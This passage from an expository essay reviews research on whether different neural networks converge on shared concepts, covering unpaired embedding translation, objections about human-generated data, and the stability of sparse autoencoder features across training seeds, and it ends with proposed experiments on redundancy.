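Natural latents can account for part of this. Many parts of a photograph reveal that it shows a cat, so a vision model that accounts for how the parts fit together must contain that information. The same is true of a language model and the sentences of a long caption. But if the caption doesn't mention the cat's pose, the language model can't have that information. The remaining difference in arrangement is compatible with the theorem, as the two codes for the three-word runs show, though it counts against the stronger idea that different networks will divide up fine detail in the same way.

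### Translating without paired examples

Text-embedding models represent passages as vectors, with similar meanings close together. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a way to translate one model's embeddings into another's without using any passage that both models had embedded.

Two models each embedded a different set of a million short passages from a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. A system called vec2vec then learned to map each model's embeddings into a shared space and from there into the other model's space. Its training penalised translations that another network could tell apart from real embeddings, embeddings that changed when translated to the other space and back, and changes in the relations between passages. Training was unstable, so the result kept was the best of several runs.

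To test a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether it was closer to the correct passage's embedding than to any of 8,191 others. Across the 20 directions of translation among five models, it was closest to the correct one 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. Translation among three of the models, GTE, Stella and E5, was easy. All three are based on an earlier language model called BERT, and their embeddings are so similar that leaving them unchanged scores at least 99%. Translation to or from the other two models, GTR and Granite, is a better test because unchanged embeddings score about 0%, and the translations still scored between 82% and 100%.

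(They also report the average cosine similarity between translations and correct embeddings, but this is less informative. From GTR to E5 it was 0.83, and a baseline method that almost never picked the right passage also scored 0.83.)

The results were much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text. Translations from GTR to E5 found the right passage 84% of the time on the original kind of text, 53% on tweets and 1% on medical records. Translations in some other directions still worked perfectly on medical records.

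This goes beyond what the natural-latent criterion predicts. Suppose Alice calls her switch positions "up" and "down", and Bob calls his "red" and "blue". If they have watched different evenings, they can't tell whether "up" means "red" or "blue", because all four positions are equally common in their records. A perfect translation exists between their concepts, but they need a shared example to find it. Unpaired translation works for text because some meanings are much more common than others and their relations to one another are uneven, which leaves few plausible ways to match two sets of embeddings.

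The compression criterion doesn't predict this result either, since equally short descriptions can have quite different geometries. The result does fit an account based on shared data and inductive bias. Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks with the same objective and kind of input.

### Do they just share human data?

People took the photographs used in these experiments, captioned them and decided which to publish. Critics of the convergence hypotheses argue that AI systems are converging on the human-scale world as people record it, not on the structure of reality. Pooling more data wouldn't fully solve this problem, because satellite images and medical scans also come from human instruments and reflect human interests.

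Huh and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that many researchers want AI systems to resemble people and that existing hardware favours certain designs. They also note that robotics has not yet shown the same convergence, and that systems built for a narrow purpose may never converge with others.

Gładziejewski considers a brain in a vat that receives exactly the same signals as an ordinary brain, but from a computer. On his account, it would extract the same patterns, including doors and cats. Two learners can therefore agree on their concepts because their data match, whatever produces the data.

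This is an objection to using today's AI systems as evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which covers many kinds of mind. A mind that sensed only magnetic fields might form quite different concepts, and comparing systems trained on photographs and English text wouldn't show whether it would. The objection doesn't apply to the natural-latent criterion itself, which already assumes shared observations.

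Models trained on scientific data provide a better test. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins on five datasets. Some take three-dimensional coordinates of atoms as input, and others take protein sequences or chemical formulas written as strings of letters. The study found significant alignment between models with different inputs, architectures and training tasks.

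The data describe the arrangement of atoms, so photographers' habits can't explain this result. It weakens the shared-data explanation but doesn't eliminate it, because chemists designed the string notation and chose which substances to study. Also, although statistically significant alignment rules out chance, the agreement could still be only coarse, like the agreement Koepke and colleagues found.

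### Which results separate the criteria?

Most of these results fit both criteria. The concept of a cat shortens the description of many pictures, and many parts of each of these pictures indicate that it shows a cat, so both criteria predict that vision models will have the concept. Both criteria also allow vision and language models to differ in fine detail, because pictures and captions contain different information.

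The close agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, is slight evidence for the compression account. Shared data and similar inductive biases would lead us to expect agreement even on fine detail, whereas natural latents predict it only for details that many parts of an image or text reveal. A next step would be to measure how redundant those details are. Huh and colleagues' proof is also some evidence for the compression account, since its learners converge even where no good natural latent exists.

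*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have reached no consensus about what the networks are converging on. Artificial data could test the two criteria more cleanly. Researchers could train networks of different designs on the three-word runs, where each word reveals the topic, and on records of the badly wired lamps, where neither lamp fully reveals the hidden switch. They could adjust the number of lamps or evenings so that both datasets offered the same saving in bits. If the networks agreed much more about the topic than about the switch, that would be evidence that redundancy matters in its own right. If they agreed equally about both, compression would be enough to explain the agreement.

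The opposite test, with redundant patterns that don't compress, isn't possible, because every exact natural latent that isn't a constant makes the data compressible.

### Love, humour and cuteness

Different kinds of mind might form different concepts even from the same data. Some critics of Wentworth argue that love and humour are natural concepts for humans but may not be for AI systems. Others point to ordinary words. "Contaminate" seems to presuppose someone with preferences, "salient" someone with limited attention, and "behind" someone looking from a particular place.

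Gładziejewski makes a similar distinction, which he traces to Dennett. Our perception of a baby's location mostly describes the world, whereas our perception of the baby as cute is more a projection of our own reactions. He suggests that many concepts lie between these extremes.

Wentworth accepts some of these examples and rejects others. Critics had included visual words such as "edge" and "dappled", but he replies that researchers found features like these in some of the first image networks they examined. Such concepts may require vision but not a human brain, and he thinks "behind" is similar. He finds the objection much more convincing for words that carry human values. An alien could still form these concepts to understand people, but it would probably have to model much of how humans learn. He also agrees that analogies, such as calling a clumsy person "butterfingers", are hard to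 handle without a general understanding of analogy. He has suggested that someone go through many natural-language examples and work out which meanings would converge.

Whether cuteness meets the natural-latent criterion depends on the choice of observables. If they are parts of a baby's face, the criterion doesn't distinguish cuteness from countless other functions of the face's shape. But cuteness is redundant across many people's reactions to the same baby if each reaction reveals how cute people generally find it. A system that fully explained those reactions could compute cuteness even if it didn't find anything cute itself.

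Colour is a real example of this. How similar two colours look depends partly on human eyes. Yet Huh and colleagues, repeating an earlier result, found that language models trained on text arrange colours in roughly the way people perceive them. Their training text contained plenty of evidence about how things look to people. The finding supports Wentworth's view that a different kind of mind can learn a concept that depends on ours. It also fits the shared-data explanation, because the evidence came from people.

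Extending such a concept to new cases is harder. Two systems might agree about every recorded instance of love and still disagree about whether some future relationship counts as love. Critics think people's answers to such questions depend on how human minds develop and reflect. The translation theorem can't settle the disagreement because it covers only observations that both systems already predict in the same way.

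## Features extracted twice from the same model

Similarity scores compare how two networks arrange a whole set of inputs, so they can't show whether a particular concept in one network has a counterpart in the other. A sharper test is to extract a list of individual concepts twice from the same network and the same text, then compare the lists. If only the random seed of the extraction changes, neither the data nor the network can explain any differences between the lists.

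The usual tool for this is a *sparse autoencoder*. A language model's internal state at each token (a word or part of a word) is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the state $x$ as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j.$$

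Here $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the direction that represents feature $j$, and $f_j(x)$ is how strongly the feature fires, which is zero for all but a few features. In a common design called TopK, only the $k$ strongest features fire at each token. Training makes the sum as close to $x$ as possible. Ideally each feature responds to something people can name, such as percent signs.

### How many features come back

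Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the features one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible. They did this once with the directions that detect features and once with the directions $d_j$ that rebuild the state. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

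Two autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their features. With nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight autoencoders. On a larger model, Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30%.

The matches were closer than chance would produce. Pythia 160M's states have 768 numbers, and the best match for a given direction among 32,768 random ones would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15. Some of the unmatched features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell about 87% of the time whether a passage would make the feature fire. Its partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and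 Belrose concluded that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. They report an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched TopK features, though many features could still lack a counterpart with an average that high. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, got an average of 0.79 on the smaller Pythia 70M with 64 features firing at each token. Only 64% of features had a match of at least 0.7 in both other runs. With 256 features firing, that share fell to 3%, partly because most of the dictionary never fired.

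### What counts as the same feature

These studies match features by direction, but a natural latent is a variable, so the natural-latent criterion depends on when a feature fires. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that even if two autoencoders reconstruct every state perfectly, a feature in one can have the same direction as a feature in the other without the two ever firing at the same time. They also prove that two features can fire in exactly the same pattern and have perpendicular directions.

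In practice, direction seems to be a good guide to when a feature fires. Lim and colleagues found that the median correlation between when a stable feature fired and when its match fired was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

Splitting is a bigger problem. Suppose one autoencoder has a feature for dogs, while another has four features for different kinds of dog, and these four fire equally often and never together. Each of the four then has a firing similarity of $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$ with the dog feature, by a formula that Suvorikova and colleagues derive. With a threshold of 0.7, we would say that the dog feature had disappeared, although the four features together determine it exactly.

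The translation theorem is about all of Bob's latents taken together. If two autoencoders reconstruct the network's state almost perfectly, we can compute from either set of features anything we can reliably compute from the state. So a low share of one-to-one matches doesn't contradict the theorem, but it does count against the stronger hope that different systems will store the same concepts as separate pieces.

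### Which features come back

The largest comparison of seeds is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the other 95. About 52% were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. (They matched only the directions $d_j$ and allowed several features to share a partner.)

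Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The two groups also respond to different things. Automatically written descriptions mention substrings for 11% of stable features and 39% of unstable ones, and phrases for 32% of stable features and 4% of unstable ones. Given only the description, GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

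This is roughly what we would expect if redundancy mattered. Several words in a phrase can each hint at its topic, whereas a substring may appear in only one token. But some stable features detect single words, and one that Paulo and Belrose matched across seeds detects percent signs. A percent sign usually appears in just one token, so a feature can recur across seeds without being very redundant across tokens. The compression account also explains the overall pattern, because stable features contribute more to the reconstruction.

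Unstable features also have more in common across seeds than one-to-one matching shows. Their individual directions change with the seed, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features together occupy much the same region of the space of states each time. For example, if states were spread evenly around a circle, an autoencoder could cover them with evenly spaced directions, and rotating all the directions by the same few degrees would work just as well. Each seed would then give different features for the same circle.

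They tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Very few of its features were stable, so the stability in the trained model isn't just a by-product of the extraction method. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score well, so a convincing description is weak evidence that a feature is real.

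### Equal quality, different features

If compression were all that mattered, two equally good dictionaries could contain different features, just as many codes for the three-word runs were equally short. Several results fit this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on a small amount of data with ones trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed the model's states nearly as well as one trained on the full amount, but only 29% of its features had a close one-to-one match in the fully trained dictionary. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was only modestly worse, but the share of matches fell to 2%.

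The design of the autoencoder also affects stability. These are some of the results of Gerasimov and colleagues for GPT-2, all with the same dictionary size:

| Design | Features firing per token | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60% | 4% |

JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each feature, explains as much variation as TopK and has a third as many unstable features. The comparison isn't perfect, because JumpReLU uses slightly more features per token. ReLU is the most stable but reconstructs the states less well.

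A dictionary that is too large can make the learned features unstable even when the true features are recoverable, because an autoencoder with spare room can represent a true feature in several acceptable ways. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and gave each autoencoder a dictionary of 160. The best matches to the true features had an average similarity of 0.95, but the average similarity between two runs was only 0.77.

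However, compression doesn't always leave this much freedom. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that some dictionary describes every state exactly, using at most $K$ features at a time. They also assume that the features' directions are sufficiently distinct and that the inputs combine the features in enough different ways. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary of the same size can describe every state exactly with at most $K$ features at a time. A smaller dictionary would need at least $2K$ features for some states.

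Their example is someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word whenever the two appear together. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would also need a word like "nosidewalk", and would have been better off with the separate words "tree" and "sidewalk".

In this theorem, agreement follows from compression and a fixed form of description, a sum of a few features, which acts like a shared language. The theorem doesn't involve redundancy, so even if every feature reappeared with every seed, this wouldn't show that the features were natural latents.

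Real data only approximately meet these assumptions, but Peng and colleagues found considerable stability in two text-embedding models, Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, and common features were more likely to recur.

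This is compatible with the low figures from Paulo and Belrose, who found that larger dictionaries overlap less. A common core of features can be stable while a long tail of rare ones varies. For Gemini, about 3,000 features persisted from the 4,096-feature dictionary, which is only 2% of the size of the largest dictionary.

In the largest dictionaries for the two embedding models, about 11,000 features (8% of each dictionary) had a match in the other model whose firing pattern correlated with theirs at 0.7 or higher. At a threshold of 0.5, 27,000 features (21%) matched. The matches included quite specific features, such as one for trade tariffs and another for comments in source code.

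### Scoring features by condensation

Eisenstat's condensation score is another way to judge extracted features. It counts the bits we must read to answer questions about the data. An early trial of the score on neural networks compared autoencoder features with principal components, the directions in which a set of states varies most. The trial turned each feature into a yes/no answer and labelled it with the token positions it was informative about.

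The first dataset was artificial, with seven planted yes/no concepts that each applied to two, four or all eight tokens. The autoencoder got 86% of the way to the ideal score, well ahead of principal components. It also scored higher than principal components on the openings of simple children's stories, where its top feature detected "once upon a time there was a".

Principal components performed best on a word-repetition task. GPT-2 read five random words followed by a repeat of the first, so the shared concept was the identity of the repeated word. There were 50 possible words, which gives an entropy of $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits. Either occurrence is enough to identify the word, so its identity is a natural latent over those two positions.

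Each method could use four yes/no features. The autoencoder's best four each detected a single word, such as "gym" or "pen". In 46 cases out of 50 none of them fired, so together they provided about 0.56 bits of information. Each principal component was on for about a fifth of the words, and four such features can provide up to 2.9 bits.

A natural latent can therefore be present in a network without showing up as a single feature. The detector for "gym" is redundant because either occurrence of the word is enough to set it. But four such detectors do not satisfy the mediation condition, because they leave most of the choice unexplained. Eisenstat's theorem predicts that two representations with good scores will agree, but the trial did not test this.

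### Does redundancy predict recurrence?

Unstable features count against the natural-latent account only if the account predicts that they will recur. To test whether they do count against it, we could measure how redundant each feature is and check whether the more redundant ones recur more often.

Suppose the observables are separate passages from the same document. Let $F$ record whether a feature fires in one passage, and let $X$ be the text of another. The share of the feature's entropy that the other passage reveals is

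$$1 - \frac{H(F \mid X)}{H(F)}.$$

A feature for legal writing should score high, because almost any passage of a contract shows what kind of document it is. A feature for an unusual word fragment should score close to zero.

We need to divide by $H(F)$ because most features are rare. A feature that fires in 1% of passages has 0.08 bits of entropy, so $H(F \mid X)$ can't exceed that even if the passages are unrelated. With a fixed tolerance of 0.1 bits, every feature this rare would count as redundant. The network must also read the passages separately, because its state at a later token contains information from earlier ones. Otherwise a feature might seem redundant just because the network had copied it forward.

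The next step is to train many autoencoders on several models and see which features recur, matching them by when they fire and allowing a group of features to match a single one. Each run should have its own initialization and data order. Otherwise the runs may look more alike than they should. For example, *Archetypal SAEs* were designed to improve stability, but *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes their gains to shared initialization.

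Redundant features also tend to be useful for compression, so a fair test would compare features that fire equally often and contribute equally to the reconstruction. If the more redundant ones still recurred more, that would support the natural-latent account, as in the proposed test on artificial data. If highly redundant features often failed to recur even as groups, that would count against the claim that systems converge on natural latents.

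Nobody seems to have published this test. Lim and colleagues came closest. They used six statistics from a single training run to predict which features would recur. Given a random stable feature and a random unstable one, their method ranks the stable one higher 87% of the time. Ranking by how often a feature fires alone gets 61%, and guessing would get 50%.

The best single predictor, at 82%, was how close a feature's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Crowded features were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in choosing directions. None of the six statistics measures redundancy across observations, but a seventh that does would be easy to add.

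Another approach would be to make some features redundant on purpose. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one group of features to stay similar across tokens of the same text, especially neighbouring ones, and leaves the rest unconstrained. Researchers could check whether the first group recurs across seeds more than the rest. The result would be weaker evidence than one from ordinary autoencoders, because the extra training objective might stabilise the features for reasons unrelated to redundancy in the text.
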